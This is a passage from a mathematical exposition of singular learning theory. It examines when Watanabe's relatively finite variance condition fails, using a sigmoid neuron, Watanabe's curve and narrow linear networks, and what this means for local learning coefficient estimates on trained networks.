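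A single sigmoid neuron computes σ(ax + b), which always rises or always falls unless a = 0, so the only symmetric functions in the model are constants. Every symmetric target therefore has a tie unless its best fit is a constant. For the trapezoid, the best constant is 0.75, with a mean squared error of 0.104, compared with 0.084 for either sloping curve. Because of this margin, a small symmetric change to the trapezoid does not remove the tie. Ties can be common among symmetric targets, even though they have zero volume among all targets.

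Exact symmetry is a strong assumption about real data, and for the neuron we can calculate the effect of a slight asymmetry. Adding 0.01x to the trapezoid raises the right-hand end by 0.02, a tenth of the noise standard deviation, and lowers the left-hand end by the same amount. The rising curve is then the only best fit, with an advantage of about 0.105 in expected log-likelihood per observation. Since s is about 4.44, its expected total advantage stays smaller than the sampling noise until n is about 1,800. At n = 600, the largest sample size in the simulation, the falling curve would still fit the data better in about 28% of samples.

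## A curve with a single best fit where the condition still fails

Relatively finite variance can fail even without a tie for best fit. In the 2010 paper that introduced the renormalizable condition, Watanabe constructed a model with one parameter and a single best fit. Essential uniqueness holds for this model, but the ratio of the variance of f to its mean is unbounded.

Each observation is a point (x, y) in the plane, and the true distribution is a standard normal centred at the origin. The model is the same normal distribution with its centre moved to

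(a, √(a⁴ − a² + 1)).

As a varies, the centre traces a curve that passes through (0, 1) at a = 0. The squared distance from the origin to the centre is a² + (a⁴ − a² + 1) = 1 + a⁴. The log loss is half this squared distance plus a constant, so K = a⁴/2 and a = 0 is the only optimal parameter. The truth is unrealizable because the curve is always at least 1 away from the origin. The truth is also singular because the second derivative of K is zero at a = 0.

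If we write the height of the curve as 1 + h(a), then h(a) is about −a²/2 for small a, and

f = a⁴/2 − ax − h(a)y, E[f²] = a² + h(a)² + a⁸/4.

Near the optimum E[f²] is close to a², so E[f]/E[f²] is close to a²/2. The ratio is about 0.005 at a = 0.1 and 0.00005 at a = 0.01, so no positive c satisfies the condition. It fails because of the term −ax, which has mean zero and so adds nothing to K, but supplies nearly all the variance. The same term also rules out the standard form used in Watanabe's proof.

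The calculations below restrict a to [−1, 1], with a uniform prior, to keep the parameter set compact. This choice affects only bounded terms in the free energy.

### The centre of curvature

The circle of radius 1 around the origin touches the curve at its best fit, (0, 1), and has the same curvature there, so the origin is the curve's centre of curvature at that point. When a increases from 0 to 0.1, the model's centre moves by about 0.1, but its distance from the truth increases only from 1 to 1.00005. The expected loss therefore barely changes, even though the distribution changes noticeably.

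The geometric criterion from regression, which involves moving the truth directly away from its best fit, applies here too, with points in the plane in place of functions. Suppose the truth is centred at (0, t) instead of the origin, with t small. Near a = 0 the excess loss relative to (0, 1) is then approximately

(ta² + a⁴)/2.

If t is positive, the truth is closer to the curve, the problem is regular, and E[f]/E[f²] tends to t/2. If t is negative, the truth is farther from the curve, and any such move, however small, replaces the single best fit at a = 0 with two equally good ones near a = ±√(|t|/2).

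Watanabe's truth, at t = 0, is the endpoint of this half-line of tied truths, so it is even more exceptional than a tie. But for small positive t, the quadratic term in K starts to matter only when n is of order 1/t³, which is a million for t = 0.01. With much less data, the posterior behaves as if t were zero.

### Where the posterior goes

Let ξ = (X_1 + … + X_n)/√n and ζ = (Y_1 + … + Y_n)/√n, which are independent standard normals. The excess loss on the sample, multiplied by n, is exactly

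nK_n(a) = na⁴/2 − √n·aξ − √n·h(a)ζ.

Near the optimum, the last term is smaller than the one before it because h(a) is of order a². If we ignore it for now and set the derivative to zero, we get 2na³ = √n·ξ, and the minimum is at

a* = (ξ/(2√n))^(1/3).

The distance from the true optimum is of order n^(−1/6). In a regular problem it would be of order n^(−1/2). (Watanabe's first formula for a* has n where it should have √n, which would make the distance of order n^(−1/3). This is probably a misprint, since the formulas that follow it use the correct order.)

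The second derivative of nK_n at a* is about 6na*², so the posterior is approximately normal around a* with standard deviation 1/√(6na*²), which is of order n^(−1/3). This standard deviation is much smaller than the distance from a* to the best parameter. If ξ = 1 and n = 1,000,000, then a* is 0.079 and the posterior standard deviation is 0.005, so the best parameter is about 15 standard deviations from the centre of the posterior. As n grows, the probability that a 95% credible interval contains the best parameter goes to zero.

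Across samples, a* is distributed as the cube root of a normal variable, up to scale, so its density is zero at the true optimum and has a peak on either side. The posterior therefore settles on one side of the best fit, depending on the sign of ξ. This resembles the false confidence in the two-coin example, but the error is less serious here because both sides approach the same distribution as n grows.

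At a*, the expected excess loss K is of order n^(−2/3), or about 0.00002 in the numerical example. This lies between the two scales where Watanabe's proof needs the condition, n^(−1/2) (here 0.001) and 1/n (here 0.000001).

The same rate occurs for averages on curved spaces. A *Fréchet mean* is the point that minimizes the average squared distance to the data, and on a sphere the second derivative of the expected squared distance can be zero at its minimum. Eltzner and Huckemann (2018), in *A Smeary Central Limit Theorem for Manifolds*, study *smeariness*, in which the fluctuations of sample means shrink more slowly than n^(−1/2). In their examples on spheres, the rate is n^(−1/6) and the limit is not normal. They note that exact smeariness almost never occurs, but that it can have serious effects in a range of nearby cases, which increase with dimension.

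Nakabayashi (2026), in *Gaussian Fluctuations of the Gradient of the Fréchet Function and Nonstandard Asymptotics*, gives a general explanation. Under mild conditions, √n times the gradient of the expected loss at the sample minimizer is approximately normal, even if the Hessian at the true minimum is singular. Inverting the gradient then gives the distribution of the minimizer. In Watanabe's model the gradient of K is 2a³, and inverting it gives the cube root. Nakabayashi also constructs an example on a flat torus in which the mean converges at rate n^(−1/2) in one direction and n^(−1/4) in another.

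### The free energy

At a*, the first two terms of nK_n add up to −(3/2)na*⁴, which is of order n^(1/3). The term with ζ contributes a random amount of order n^(1/6). Integrating over the approximately normal posterior adds half the logarithm of 6na*², which is ⅓ log n plus a bounded amount because na*² is of order n^(2/3). Together,

F_n = nL_n(w0) − (3/2)|ξ/2|^(4/3) · n^(1/3) + ½|ξ/2|^(2/3) · ζ · n^(1/6) + ⅓ log n + a bounded term.

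The average of |ξ/2|^(4/3) is about 0.330, and the term with ζ averages to zero, so

E[F_n] = nL(w0) − 0.495 n^(1/3) + ⅓ log n + a bounded term.

The learning coefficient λ does not appear in this formula. Since K = a⁴/2, the parameters with K below ε fill an interval whose length is proportional to ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4. Watanabe's formula would therefore give ¼ log n and no power of n.

At n = 1,000,000, the predicted penalty ¼ log n is about 3.5. The actual logarithmic term is 4.6, but the n^(1/3) term averages −49.5. The free energy is about 45 below nL_n(w0) on average, with a standard deviation of about 48 across samples. The √n term for the two coins would be about −338 at this sample size.

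### Prediction

Two effects of order n^(−2/3) determine the generalization loss. The posterior is centred on a* instead of 0, which costs K(a*) = a*⁴/2. But the predictive distribution averages over a range of parameters, and by the concavity of the logarithm this lowers the loss by about half the posterior variance of f on a new observation, or 1/(12na*²). Hence

G_n − L(w0) ≈ (½|ξ/2|^(4/3) − (1/12)|ξ/2|^(−2/3)) · n^(−2/3).

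The average cost is 0.165 n^(−2/3) and the average benefit is 0.330 n^(−2/3), exactly twice as large. Therefore

E[G_n] = L(w0) − 0.165 n^(−2/3) + smaller terms.

As with ties, the expected loss rises toward L(w0) from below as data accumulate. The loss is below L(w0) in about 59% of samples. In the rest, ξ is large enough to push the loss above L(w0). At n = 1,000,000, the average loss is about 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ below L(w0), whereas under the λ/n law it would be 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ above.

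Watanabe derives the same rate with a larger constant. The formulas contain a number Q, printed as 2^(7/6) · Γ(7/6)/√(2π) ≈ 0.831, where Γ is the gamma function. This is the average of |ξ|^(4/3), but the derivation requires the average of |ξ/2|^(4/3). The printed value therefore appears to lack a factor 2^(−4/3), and Q should be 0.330. As a check, one more sample changes the free energy term −0.495 n^(1/3) by −0.165 n^(−2/3), which agrees with Watanabe's formula −(Q/2)n^(−2/3) only if Q is 0.330. The correction does not affect the exponents.

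The functional variance V_n is approximately n times the posterior variance of a, or 1/(6a*²). Its average is 0.66 n^(1/3), which is about 66 at n = 1,000,000. This average has no finite limit as n grows, so the singular fluctuation ν does not exist here.

This growth keeps WAIC correct on average. The training loss averages 0.824 n^(−2/3) below L(w0), and the correction V_n/n adds back 0.659 n^(−2/3). WAIC therefore averages 0.165 n^(−2/3) below L(w0), as does the generalization loss. Watanabe suggests that a more general law may cover models whether or not they satisfy the condition.

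On individual samples, the sum of G_n − L(w0) and WAIC − L_n(w0) is no longer nearly constant. To leading order it is

−|ξ/2|^(4/3) · n^(−2/3),

which varies from sample to sample as much as the two losses themselves do. Watanabe studied only the averages and left the behaviour on individual samples to later work.

### What an estimate of λ returns

Researchers usually estimate λ from the loss of parameters drawn from a tempered posterior. Lau and colleagues use

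λ̂ = nβ · (average of L_n(w) − L_n(w*)), with β = 1/log n,

where the average is over a tempered posterior that stays near a chosen parameter w*. The formula relies on WBIC theory, in which the tempered average of nK_n is about λ/β.

In Watanabe's model, tempering widens the posterior but leaves it centred on a* and, for large n, approximately normal. The posterior average of nK_n is then its minimum value plus 1/(2β), as in any regular problem with one parameter. If w* is the empirical minimizer a*, the minimum value cancels and λ̂ approaches ½, twice the true value.

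If w* is the true optimum a = 0, the minimum does not cancel, and to leading order

λ̂ ≈ ½ − (3/2)|ξ/2|^(4/3) · n^(1/3)/log n.

This estimate averages about −3.1 at n = 1,000,000 and diverges to minus infinity as n grows, although a learning coefficient is always positive. The estimate is negative because typical parameters from the tempered posterior fit the sample better than the true optimum does.

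When relatively finite variance holds, the difference between nL_n at the true optimum and at the empirical minimum stays bounded. Dividing it by log n sends it to zero, so the choice between the two centres doesn't matter in the limit. In this model the difference grows like n^(1/3). Lau and colleagues define the estimator at a minimum of the expected loss, but that minimum is unknown in practice, so they use the one found by training. An analyst who did the same here would get a stable and plausible answer of ½, with no sign that anything was wrong.

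Another estimator doesn't require choosing a centre. Watanabe proves that under relatively finite variance we can estimate λ by calculating the average of nL_n at two values of β, both proportional to 1/log n, and dividing the difference between the averages by the difference in 1/β. In this model the minimum cancels again, and the estimate also approaches ½.

The model therefore has three different coefficients:

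- λ = ¼ describes how the volume of nearly optimal parameters shrinks around a = 0.
- The free energy contains ⅓ log n because the curvature of nK_n at a* grows like n^(2/3).
- The estimators return ½ because they change the temperature at a fixed sample size, and at a fixed sample size the loss around a* is approximately quadratic.

In a regular problem, all three would be ½.

WBIC has the correct n^(1/3) term but has ½ log n where the free energy has ⅓ log n, so it is too high by about (log n)/6, or 2.3 at n = 1,000,000. The tempered average equals the free energy at an inverse temperature of about 1.5/log n, rather than the standard theory's 1/log n.

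### How large the deviation can be

Nagayasu and Watanabe compare this example with their √n term for ties and predict that the extreme order is √n for the free energy and 1/√n for the generalization loss. Nagayasu repeats the prediction in the thesis but does not prove it.

For the free energy, the bound follows from Watanabe's result that the noise in nK_n is at most of order √n, even without relatively finite variance. Let M_n be the largest value of √n · |K(w) − K_n(w)| over the whole parameter set, which is therefore bounded in probability. Since K is never negative, nK_n(w) is at least −√n · M_n for every w, and therefore

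F_n ≥ nL_n(w0) − √n · M_n.

For the upper bound, the parameters with K below 1/n alone contribute enough to the marginal likelihood to keep F_n below nL_n(w0) + √n · M_n + λ log n plus a bounded term. So if the other assumptions hold, a failure of the condition can change the free energy by at most order √n.

The average free energy satisfies a stronger upper bound. The free energy is a concave function of the sample loss L_n, so by Jensen's inequality its average is at most its value with L_n replaced by L. That value is nL(w0) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n plus a bounded term, the same as in Watanabe's formula. Violating the condition can therefore lower the average free energy, but cannot raise it by more than a bounded amount.

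These bounds also limit the generalization loss, because its averages add up to the average free energy. If E[G_n] − L(w0) follows a power law that shrinks more slowly than 1/n, the difference must be negative and shrink at least as fast as 1/√n. This supports the second half of the prediction for every model whose average loss follows a power law.

Variants of the same curve fill the gap between n^(1/3) and √n. Replace a⁴ under the square root with a^(2k), so that the squared distance from the truth is 1 + a^(2k) and the curve follows the circle more closely as k increases. The signal na^(2k) and the noise √n·a now balance where a is of order n^(−1/(4k−2)), and the free energy falls by order

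n^((k−1)/(2k−1)).

For k = 1 the curve is a straight line, the problem is regular, and the exponent is zero. The exponent is 1/3 for Watanabe's curve, 2/5 for k = 3 and 3/7 for k = 4, and it approaches 1/2 as k increases.

The limiting case is the circle itself, where every point fits equally well. For this continuum of ties, we can calculate the free energy directly. With a uniform prior on the circle,

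E[F_n] = nL(w0) − 1.25√n + ¼ log n + a bounded term,

where 1.25 is the average length of the random vector (ξ, ζ).

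## A linear network too narrow for its target

To check relatively finite variance, we need to know the best fit, and for most neural networks nobody can calculate it exactly. A linear network with a narrow hidden layer is an exception. It computes

y = BAx + noise,

where x is a vector of M inputs, A is an r × M matrix of weights, B is an N × r matrix of weights, and the noise is standard normal in each of the N outputs. Statisticians call this model *reduced-rank regression*. The product BA can be any N × M matrix of rank at most r, so the hidden layer limits which linear maps the network can compute.

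Suppose the data come from y = Tx + noise, where the rank of T is greater than r. The truth is then unrealizable. It is also singular, because multiplying A by an invertible r × r matrix and B by its inverse leaves BA unchanged. The guarantees for realizable and regular truths therefore don't apply. The guarantee for convex models doesn't apply either, because the average of two matrices of rank 1 usually has rank 2.

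### The gap between singular values

Suppose also that the inputs are *whitened*, which means that they have mean zero and variance one and are uncorrelated. The mean squared difference between the outputs of two linear maps is then the sum of the squared entries of the difference between their matrices, written ‖·‖². If A0 is the product BA at the best fit, the excess loss is

K = ½(‖T − BA‖² − ‖T − A0‖²).

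If the weights are bounded and the inputs have finite fourth moments, we can replace E[f²] with ‖BA − A0‖² up to a constant factor, as in the earlier regression models. Relatively finite variance then amounts to the inequality

‖T − BA‖² − ‖T − A0‖² ≥ c · ‖BA − A0‖² for some c > 0.

To find A0, we write T as a sum s_1u_1v_1ᵀ + s_2u_2v_2ᵀ + …, where the v_i are perpendicular unit vectors in the input space, the u_i are perpendicular unit vectors in the output space, and s_1 ≥ s_2 ≥ … ≥ 0. T maps each v_i to u_i scaled by the *singular value* s_i. By the Eckart–Young theorem, keeping only the first r terms gives a nearest matrix to T of rank at most r.

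The geometric reading of the condition now gives the largest possible c. The inequality holds with a given c below 1 exactly when A0 is still a nearest matrix after we move the truth 1/(1 − c) times as far from it. This move leaves s_1, …, s_r unchanged and multiplies all the later singular values by 1/(1 − c). A0 therefore remains a nearest matrix as long as s_{r+1}/(1 − c) is at most s_r, and the largest constant is

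c = 1 − s_{r+1}/s_r.

The condition holds exactly when there is a gap between the r-th singular value and the next.

We can also see which networks attain this constant. Starting from A0, turn u_r towards u_{r+1} and v_r towards v_{r+1} by the same angle θ, and keep the stretch s_r. The squared distance from A0 is then 2s_r² sin²θ, and the excess loss is

K = s_r(s_r − s_{r+1}) sin²θ.

The ratio of 2K to the squared distance is 1 − s_{r+1}/s_r at every angle, however small, so considering only parameters near the best fit would not give a larger constant.

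Barber and Ha (2017), in *Gradient descent with nonconvex constraints*, prove an equivalent inequality for a different purpose. They study when gradient descent succeeds on sets that are not convex, and they show that

⟨BA − A0, T − A0⟩ ≤ (s_{r+1}/(2s_r)) · ‖BA − A0‖²,

where ⟨·,·⟩ multiplies two matrices entry by entry and adds the results. Expanding the squares in the earlier inequality gives the same constant. Their proof also enlarges the misfit until A0 is about to lose its place as a nearest matrix, and their example of equality is the quarter turn, θ = 90°. They measure how far the set is from convex at A0 by 1/(2s_r), which has no upper limit over the whole set because s_r can be arbitrarily small.

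If s_r = s_{r+1}, the excess loss is zero all along the turn, so different matrices fit equally well. The condition can therefore fail in this network only through such a tie, whereas on Watanabe's curve it fails even though the best fit is unique.

### A wide gap and a narrow one

Let T be the diagonal matrix diag(3, 2, 1) and let the hidden layer have a single unit. The best fit is diag(3, 0, 0), and c = 1 − 2/3 = 1/3. If we move the truth directly away from the best fit, it reaches a tie at diag(3, 3, 1.5), where its distance from that fit is 1.5 times the original. As a check, the quarter turn gives diag(0, 3, 0), whose squared error is 11, compared with 5 for the best fit. The difference is 6, which is a third of 18, the squared distance between the two fits.

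For diag(2, 1.9, 1), c is only 0.05. The squared distance between the best fit, diag(2, 0, 0), and its quarter turn, diag(0, 2, 0), is 8, but their expected losses differ by only 0.2. With Gaussian inputs, the standard deviation of their log-likelihood ratio on one observation is about 4.7, so it takes about 560 observations for the best fit's expected total advantage to equal the standard deviation of the total log-likelihood ratio. For diag(3, 2, 1), it takes 7 observations.

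The constant in E[f] ≥ c · E[f²] is smaller than these values of c, because the misfit adds to the variance. With Gaussian inputs, the lowest value of E[f]/E[f²] near the best fit is about 0.05 for diag(3, 2, 1) and about 0.009 for diag(2, 1.9, 1).

The narrow gap also makes the fitted network less accurate. With 10,000 observations, the best-fitting network's output direction tilts from u_1 towards u_2 by a random angle, with a standard deviation of 0.8 degrees for diag(3, 2, 1) and 6.9 degrees for diag(2, 1.9, 1).

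The gap depends on the inputs as well as on T. If the inputs have covariance matrix Σ instead of being whitened, the relevant singular values are those of TΣ^(1/2). For example, T = diag(2, 2, 1) gives a tie with whitened inputs, but doubling the scale of the first input changes TΣ^(1/2) to diag(4, 2, 1), for which c = 1/2.

### Equal singular values

With whitened inputs and one hidden unit, the target diag(2, 2, 1) has c = 0. Its best fits are the matrices 2uuᵀ, where u = (cos θ, sin θ, 0) for any angle θ. These matrices give a continuum of different distributions with the same expected loss.

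Nagayasu and Watanabe's proof of the √n theorem does not cover this case, because its error bound, log k for k optimal distributions, gives no bound when k is infinite. The coefficient of √n, which is the expected maximum of a Gaussian process over the optimal set, still makes sense for a continuum. For complicated optimal sets, they mention the *tube method*, which approximates the distribution of such a maximum, and *chaining*, which bounds its expected value.

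Here we can calculate everything directly. With Gaussian inputs, the log-likelihood of the sample at angle θ is a term that does not depend on θ plus approximately

√n · (G cos 2θ + H sin 2θ),

where G and H are independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 6. The largest value over θ is √n · √(G² + H²), which averages 3.07√n. The posterior concentrates around the angle that attains this maximum, within a range proportional to n^(−1/4), and the small prior probability of this range adds ¼ log n to the free energy. The matrices of rank 1 form a five-dimensional surface, and the loss increases in the four directions other than θ, which together add 2 log n. Hence

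E[F_n] = nL(w0) − 3.07√n + (9/4) log n + a bounded term.

A continuum of ties therefore changes the logarithmic term. The volume of nearly optimal parameters gives λ = 2, and a direct extension of the theorem for finitely many ties would keep 2 as the coefficient. The additional ¼ is the same as for the circle of ties in the plane, where the posterior also concentrated near one point on a curve.

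At n = 10,000, the √n term lowers the free energy by about 307 on average, and the logarithmic term raises it by about 21. The posterior standard deviation of θ is typically about 1.6 degrees, although every angle is equally good and chance determines which one the posterior concentrates around. The two-coin example shows the same false confidence, but here the possible answers form a continuous range.

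A matrix drawn at random from a probability density almost never has two equal singular values, but symmetry can produce them. A linear *autoencoder*, which is trained to reproduce its input through a narrow hidden layer, has the identity matrix as its target. If the inputs are whitened, all the singular values are 1, and all projections onto r-dimensional subspaces fit equally well. If the inputs are not whitened, the singular values are the standard deviations of the data along its principal components. The best fit then keeps the first r components, and c is 1 minus the ratio of the (r + 1)-th standard deviation to the r-th.

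### The learning coefficient

If there is a gap, the excess loss is comparable to the squared distance from the best fit. Let ρ = s_{r+1}/s_r. Then

(1 − ρ) · ‖BA − A0‖² ≤ 2K ≤ (1 + ρ) · ‖BA − A0‖².

We have already proved the left-hand inequality. For the right-hand one, we replace the target T with its reflection through A0, which is A0 − (T − A0). This matrix has the same singular values and best fit as T, so the inner product of T − A0 and BA − A0 satisfies the same bound with its sign reversed.

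Watanabe's 2024 review lists a comparison rule for learning coefficients. If one excess loss is at most a constant times another, and the prior is the same, then the first has a λ no larger than the second's. Applying the rule in both directions shows that K and ‖BA − A0‖² have the same λ. The second expression doesn't contain the truth T, so we can calculate λ as if A0 were the true matrix.

The network has r(M + N) weights. Near A0, whose rank is exactly r, the r² directions that correspond to an invertible r × r matrix leave the product unchanged. The squared distance is approximately quadratic in the others, so

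λ = r(M + N − r)/2 and m = 1.

With three inputs, three outputs and one hidden unit, λ = 5/2. The BIC penalty would use 3, half the number of weights.

The value of λ is 5/2 for both diag(3, 2, 1) and diag(2, 1.9, 1), so it does not depend on the size of the gap. The singular fluctuation ν grows without limit as the gap closes, and with Gaussian inputs it is about 7.6 for the first target and 31 for the second. In both cases the expected generalization loss is 2.5/n above L(w0) to leading order, but the training loss is lower than the generalization loss by about 15/n for the first target and 63/n for the second.

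The same reasoning applies when the true mean function μ*(x) is nonlinear. Let T be the matrix of its best linear approximation, E[μ*(x)xᵀ]. The remaining error is uncorrelated with the inputs, so it adds the same amount to the squared error of every linear network and cancels from K. The criterion then applies to the singular values of T if the outputs also have finite fourth moments. If T has rank at most r, the best fit is T itself and the condition holds with c = 1, even though the network cannot represent the true function.

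### Published coefficients for linear networks

Most published learning coefficients for these networks assume that the network can represent the true matrix. Aoyagi and Watanabe calculated λ in 2005 for every combination of layer sizes and true rank, as *Real Log Canonical Thresholds at Non-singular Points* (2024) notes. In experiments reported in 2007, Watanabe fitted networks with one to six hidden units to data from a true matrix of rank 3, with six inputs and six outputs. He gave no theoretical values for one and two hidden units, because those networks cannot represent the true matrix. For whitened inputs, the formula above gives λ = 5.5 for one hidden unit if the true matrix's first singular value is larger than its second, and λ = 10 for two hidden units if the second is larger than the third.

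A network that is too narrow is in one respect easier to analyse than one that is wide enough: provided that there is a gap, its λ does not depend on the exact rank of the true matrix. *A Bayesian information criterion for singular models* (2013) describes a circular problem in choosing the rank of a regression. The penalty depends on λ, which depends on the true rank that the analyst is trying to find. For example, with three inputs, three outputs and two hidden units, λ is 3.5 if the true matrix has rank 1 and 4 if it has rank 2. If the true rank is 3 and there is a gap, λ is again 4, because a true matrix whose rank is at least the number of hidden units uses all of them.

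Aoyagi extended the calculation to *deep linear networks*, which multiply several weight matrices together. *Geometry of fibers of the multiplication map of deep linear neural networks* (2024) notes that this work assumes a linear truth whose rank is at most the narrowest width, which makes the truth realizable. In *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory*, Aoyagi (2025) instead assumes relatively finite variance, but then writes K as half the mean squared distance between the network's function and its best fit. This equation is not exact for a linear truth that the network is too narrow to represent. With a gap, 2K lies between 1 − ρ and 1 + ρ times the mean squared distance. This difference does not affect λ, so Aoyagi's formula remains correct for a truth outside the network. Without a gap, the formula can fail. For diag(2, 2, 1), treating one of the tied fits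 as the truth would give λ = 5/2 instead of 2.

A deep linear network whose narrowest hidden layer has r units computes the same maps as BA, so the gap criterion and the value of c do not change. λ does not change either, because Aoyagi gives it as r(M + N − r)/2 whenever some layer has exactly as many units as the rank of the best fit, whatever the depth and the other widths. For example, inserting a layer of 100 units between the three inputs and the single hidden unit increases the number of weights from 6 to 403 but leaves λ at 5/2. If every layer also has biases, λ increases by ½ for each output.

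Lau and colleagues tested their estimator of λ on deep linear networks because these are the most realistic networks with known exact values. They state Aoyagi's formula on the assumption that relatively finite variance holds. For each test, they drew the depth, widths and weights at random and gave about half of the weight matrices a random rank. They used the network's own outputs, without added noise, as the labels, so the condition holds by construction. The estimates agreed closely with the formula for networks with up to 100 million parameters, both at the weights that generated the labels and at weights found by training.

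The same experiment with labels from a matrix of higher rank would test the formula for a truth outside the network, but it would not detect a tie. Around the weights that fit the sample best, the sample loss is approximately quadratic in all five directions that change the function, even for diag(2, 2, 1). For large n, the estimator therefore returns 5/2 for both this target and diag(3, 2, 1). The functional variance V_n, which WAIC already uses, would distinguish the two targets. With Gaussian inputs and n = 10,000, it averages about 15 for diag(3, 2, 1) and about 300 for diag(2, 2, 1), where it keeps growing like √n.

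## What has been checked for trained neural networks

The singular values show whether relatively finite variance holds for a linear network with a known target. When a nonlinear network is trained on images or text, nobody knows the true distribution or the best fit, so researchers assume the condition or leave open whether it holds. A limited search of papers up to November 2026 found no test of the condition for a nonlinear network trained on real data.

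The gap matters because researchers now apply Watanabe's theory to trained networks, including language models, mostly through a local version of the learning coefficient.

### The local learning coefficient

Lau and colleagues take weights w* at a local minimum of the expected loss L, and a ball around w* small enough that no weights inside it have a lower loss. The *local learning coefficient* λ(w*) is the learning coefficient when the weights are restricted to this ball. *Almost Bayesian* (2025) notes that λ(w*) depends on the ball's radius but cannot increase as the ball grows, because the most degenerate point in the ball determines its value.

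If relatively finite variance holds in the ball, and no equally good weights there are more degenerate than w*, the free energy of the ball, F_n(ball), follows Watanabe's formula with λ(w*) in place of λ. We could estimate λ(w*) by subtracting nL_n(w*) from F_n(ball) and dividing by log n, but computing F_n(ball) is too expensive for a large network. Lau and colleagues therefore make three approximations. They replace the ball with a Gaussian penalty on the distance from w*, which gives the local posterior

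exp(−nβL_n(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²), up to a constant factor.

They then set β = 1/log n and replace the free energy with an average loss, as in WBIC. This gives the same estimator λ̂ as in the curve example, nβ times the average of L_n(w) − L_n(w*). They approximate the average with *stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics* (SGLD), which starts at w* and repeatedly takes a small gradient step on a random batch of data and adds Gaussian noise. With a million observations, nβ is about 72,000, so an estimate of 100 means that the average loss of the sampled weights is only 0.0014 above the loss at w*.

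Lau and colleagues applied the estimator to ResNet18, an image classifier, trained on CIFAR-10 photographs. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all gave lower estimates and higher test accuracy. Nobody knows the true coefficients for this network, so Lau and colleagues interpret only the differences between estimates.

### What the papers assume

In Lau and colleagues' linear-network experiments and some of their nonlinear ones, a target network of the same family generates the labels, so the truth is realizable and the condition holds. For real data, they write that it is "unclear how reasonable" the assumption is. Their local version also requires the condition, because they use it to derive the free energy of the ball.

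In *Variational Bayesian Neural Networks via Resolution of Singularities*, Susan Wei and Edmund Lau similarly assume Watanabe's renormalizable condition for unrealizable truths, and they expect the theory to be considerably harder without it. They tested ReLU, tanh and linear networks, but the labels always came from a network in the model.

Nagayasu writes that the condition holds when the truth is regular or the misfit is close to zero, and that other cases are unclear. But a small misfit, such as a low loss on real data, doesn't guarantee the condition. A linear network with one hidden unit has several different best fits to the target diag(ε, ε) however small ε is, although their squared error is only ε².

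Takio and Suzuki reserve the word "singular" for models that are not regular but have relatively finite variance. In their terminology, a model that violates this variance condition is neither regular nor singular.

*From Global to Local* (2025), a comparison of sampling algorithms, states both parts of the condition. Its first experiments use linear networks whose targets are realizable. It then estimates coefficients for attention heads in a four-layer transformer trained on the Pile, a large text dataset. That experiment compares the stability of two samplers and does not compare the mean and variance of the loss differences.

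Other papers introduce the theory more briefly. *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025) defines the local coefficient "under some technical hypotheses". *The Loss Kernel* (2025) mentions the usual assumption that the model is analytic, or at least piecewise analytic. *Structural Inference* (2025) and *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) use the local posterior to study small language models, and *Structural Inference* takes w* to be a local minimizer of the expected loss. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) describes a further step, in which neighbourhoods of the weights along a training run are treated as separate Bayesian models.

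### What working locally repairs

Restricting the weights to a small ball excludes distant weights that fit equally well. For example, the sigmoid neuron's two best fits to the trapezoid are 10.26 apart, so a small ball around one does not contain the other. Watanabe's formula describes the free energy of this ball, although it fails for the whole model.

The local formula doesn't determine which region the full posterior concentrates in. Watanabe's 2024 review compares regions by nL(w_k) + λ_k log n, where w_k is the best parameter in region k. But if two regions have the same L(w_k) and give different distributions, sampling noise eventually outweighs the difference between their λ_k log n terms as n grows.

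The Gaussian penalty is also a weaker restriction than a ball. Lau and colleagues prove that the local posterior yields some coefficient, but they only conjecture that it equals λ(w*) under suitable conditions on γ. The choice of γ matters for the neuron. With γ = 1, the value *From Global to Local* uses for linear networks, the penalty at the other optimum is about 53 units of log-probability. At n = 1,000,000 and β = 1/log n, the random difference in fit between the two optima has a standard deviation of about 320 units. The local posterior would therefore give more weight to the distant optimum than to w* in about 43% of datasets.

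A sampler that starts at w* would still stay near it, because any path to the other optimum crosses a barrier of about 18,000 units. In this example, the estimate stays local because the sampler fails to explore the whole distribution.

### What working locally does not repair

A smaller ball doesn't help when the condition fails arbitrarily close to w*, as it does on Watanabe's curve and in the wave model with the truth at the centre of the circle.

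Moving along a flat direction doesn't change the network's function, so f = 0 and the inequality holds with both sides equal to zero. Problems arise in directions where the predictions change noticeably but the expected loss hardly changes.

Some papers estimate the coefficient of one component, such as an attention head, by varying its weights and keeping the others fixed. If the condition holds for all weights in the ball, it also holds for this subset, with the same constant. The reverse is not true, since the condition may fail only when two heads change together.

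The theory also requires w* to be a local minimum of the expected loss. If it isn't, some nearby weights have a lower expected loss, which makes E[f] negative there, and no positive c satisfies the inequality. The estimate also becomes too low, falling by about nβΔ if the sampler finds a nearby minimum whose sample loss is lower by Δ. With a million observations, a Δ of 0.0001 lowers the estimate by about 7.

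This problem affects checkpoints from the middle of training, for which *From Global to Local* also estimates coefficients. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) calls the penalty that researchers need in such cases "ad-hoc". It proposes replacing the loss with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the predictions move from those of the trained network. The trained weights are then an exact minimum by definition. In effect, the network's own predictions become the true distribution, so the truth is realizable and relatively finite variance holds if the tails are not too heavy. But the resulting volume describes the network's function and doesn't measure how the loss on real data behaves around the trained weights.

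### Measuring the ratio directly

The most direct test would compare the two sides of the inequality at weights w near w*. For each observation in a fresh dataset, an experimenter would calculate how much the loss changes between w* and w. The average change estimates E[f], and the average squared change estimates E[f²]. If the ratio E[f]/E[f²] stays above some positive number as w approaches w*, this supports the condition. If the ratio keeps falling toward zero, the condition is probably false.

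The test doesn't require posterior samples, but the choice of w matters. In a network with millions of weights, a random change affects the loss mostly through steep directions, so it could miss a few harmful directions. The experimenter should search for the w with the lowest ratio instead of choosing w at random.

Second derivatives can guide this search. As in the regular case, if vᵀIv is positive, the ratio along a direction v tends to vᵀJv/(2vᵀIv), where J is the Hessian of L at w* and I is the covariance matrix of the gradient. If vᵀJv is zero and vᵀIv is positive, the ratio goes to zero and the condition fails. This cannot happen when the truth is realizable, because then I = J. On Watanabe's curve, J = 0 and I = 1, so the test would detect the failure. If vᵀJv and vᵀIv are both zero, as they often are in singular networks, higher-order terms determine whether the condition holds,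 and the experimenter has to measure the ratio at finite distances.

#### Why the training data are not enough

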